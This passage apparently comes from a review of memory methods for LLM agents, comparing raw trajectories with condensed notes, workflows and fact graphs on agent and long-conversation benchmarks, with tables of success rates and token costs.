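He and colleagues also tested memory on agent tasks. An agent running on Qwen3.5-4B used experience from training tasks, and its memory was frozen before it attempted new ones. The raw-history baseline found the two past tasks with the most similar descriptions and put their full trajectories into the prompt. The memory methods condensed experience into step-by-step workflows (Memᵖ), general strategies (ReasoningBank), skills (SkillPro), or insights and shortened trajectories linked in a graph (G-Memory).

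The table gives each benchmark's own score on a scale from 0 to 100. ALFWorld covers household tasks, WebShop and Mind2Web cover web tasks, BigCodeBench covers programming, and AppWorld and τ²-Bench cover tool use.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | Mind2Web | BigCodeBench | AppWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| Raw trajectories | 73.1 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 69.0 |
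| Memᵖ | 76.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 78.0 |
| SkillPro | 47.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 55.0 |

On the web tasks, workflows from Memᵖ beat raw trajectories by 6.1 points on WebShop and 2.6 on Mind2Web. But raw trajectories lowered the agent's score on both benchmarks compared with no memory, and on WebShop the agent did best without any. An evaluator who left out the run without memory would have mistaken the workflows' smaller loss on WebShop for a gain. ReasoningBank's strategies beat having no memory on Mind2Web, but only by 1.4 points.

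On tool use, three of the four methods scored well below raw trajectories. This may be because condensing drops exact details such as the arguments of a call, as Wang and colleagues suggested for EvoMemBench. G-Memory, which keeps shortened trajectories alongside its general insights, tied with the baseline on AppWorld and scored 9 points higher on τ²-Bench, though that lead could be due to chance because there were only 100 τ²-Bench tasks.

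Raw trajectories also raised average token use on ALFWorld from 76,000 to 235,000 per task, about the same as Memᵖ, whose figure includes the tokens used to write its workflows.

### The same trajectory in four forms

In these comparisons, each method may retrieve different past tasks, so the scores depend on both which tasks the agent received and the form they came in. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the selected trajectory the same and varied only its form. They collected 623 successful trajectories from WebArena, WorkArena and AppWorld and wrote 2,391 new tasks that follow the same procedures, mostly with details such as users, files or dates changed. For each new task, a search found five candidate trajectories and a ranking step selected one.

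The agent then attempted the task with no memory, with the full trajectory, with a general summary written in advance, or with a note written for the new task. This note lists the steps that still apply, the details to look up again, when to ignore the old procedure, and a final check. All runs used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Form | Average success | Actions (API calls) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
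| No memory | 38.4% | 24.6 | 15,200 |
| General summary | 47.9% | 20.8 | 8,100 |
| Full trajectory | 51.6% | 21.9 | 18,400 |
| Note for the new task | 62.3% | 16.7 | 9,400 |

The full trajectory beat the summary, as raw records often do. But the note a model wrote from that same trajectory raised success by another 10.7 points and used about half as many tokens, including those used to write it.

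Changed details explain much of the difference. In the warranty task on ServiceNow, the route through the menus stays the same for every laptop, but the name in the "Assigned to" filter must change. An agent that reads the full record of an earlier search might copy the old name. When many details changed, agents with full trajectories repeated an outdated value on 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with notes. A full trajectory's advantage over no memory fell from 26.9 points when nothing had changed to 2.2 points after large changes, while a note's advantage fell only from 29.6 to 20.1. Full trajectories also helped less when they were longer, raising success by 18.4 points at 5 to 10 actions but by 2.9 points at more than 35.

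Better search would have helped little here. A perfect choice among the candidates would have raised the agent's success by only 1.8 points, partly because Li and colleagues built every new task from a trajectory in the collection. A suitable record therefore almost always existed, which may not be true of real histories. The collection also contained only successful attempts, so the study can't show how to reuse a failure.

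The summary and the note differ in timing as well as form, since the summary's writer had to guess which parts of the episode would matter later, while the note's writer knew the new task. These results support keeping the complete record and condensing it when a task arrives.

### What raw records cost

Plain retrieval is quick to set up because no model has to write notes. Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of nearly a million tokens into several systems. The plain retrieval system, RAW-RAG, took 20 minutes to store it, the next fastest took over three hours, and the slowest took 27 hours.

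Condensed notes can save tokens when the model later reads them. On LongMemEval with GPT-5.6 Luna, He and colleagues measured about 900 tokens per question for LightMem and 2,700 for one-round retrieval. Building LightMem's store took about 52,000 tokens per history, so LightMem would need about 29 questions about the same history to make up for those tokens. It also answered 77% of questions correctly, against 82% for retrieval. However, LightMem uses fewer tokens from the first question than placing the entire 115,000-token history in each prompt.

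Agent records quickly become too long to fit in a prompt. Huang and colleagues could not run the full-history method on either of their agent benchmarks because the records exceeded the context window of every model they used. The trajectories in *Beyond Retrieval* were much shorter. A run that included one used 18,400 tokens in total, while the median trajectory in LongMemEval-V2 has over 100,000. In the LongMemEval-V2 oracle study, models did much better with the relevant pages and notes than with complete trajectories.

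Processed memories also did better in some of the tests by Huang and colleagues. With Qwen3-32B on LoCoMo, a graph of linked facts answered 68% of questions correctly, against 58% for search by meaning and 49% for keyword search. But the graph took 10 to 30 times as long per question, and the simple methods might have done better if combined and reranked. On ALFWorld, an agent using distilled strategies succeeded on 32% of tasks, compared with 22% for one using keyword search over raw trajectories, a statistically significant difference. Distilled strategies didn't score highest with either of the other two models.

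Accuracy on LoCoMo rose as the system returned more entries, but success on ALFWorld with distilled strategies fell by about 7 points when it returned five entries instead of one. Huang and colleagues found that the model's attention moved from the current situation towards the retrieved text, which suits answering questions about the past but not choosing the next action.

Raw records can also bring back information a user wants the system to ignore. In one of the Memory Tax examples, a user asked an assistant to forget an interest in science documentaries. Plain retrieval returned the request and an older reply that mentioned the interest, and the model recommended a science documentary. MAGMA had stored the request as a preference to avoid such films, and the model suggested a comedy series. In a similar case about antique maps, though, MAGMA restated the detail the user wanted forgotten,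 and the model used it.

Extracted facts are easier to match to a question than raw dialogue, according to *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), but a system that keeps only the facts permanently loses the other details. Storing the dialogue as well avoids that loss. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents on a series of puzzles. Agents that could choose when to condense their records mostly kept the raw episodes and were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense them.

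He et al. had memory systems search the original history as well as their own entries and rank the results together. With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, this raised SimpleMem's score from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above two-round retrieval, and cut its memory tax from 12.0 to 5.2 points. On PersonaMem-v2, the same change raised MemoryOS's score from 48.2% to 53.0%, above both versions of plain retrieval.
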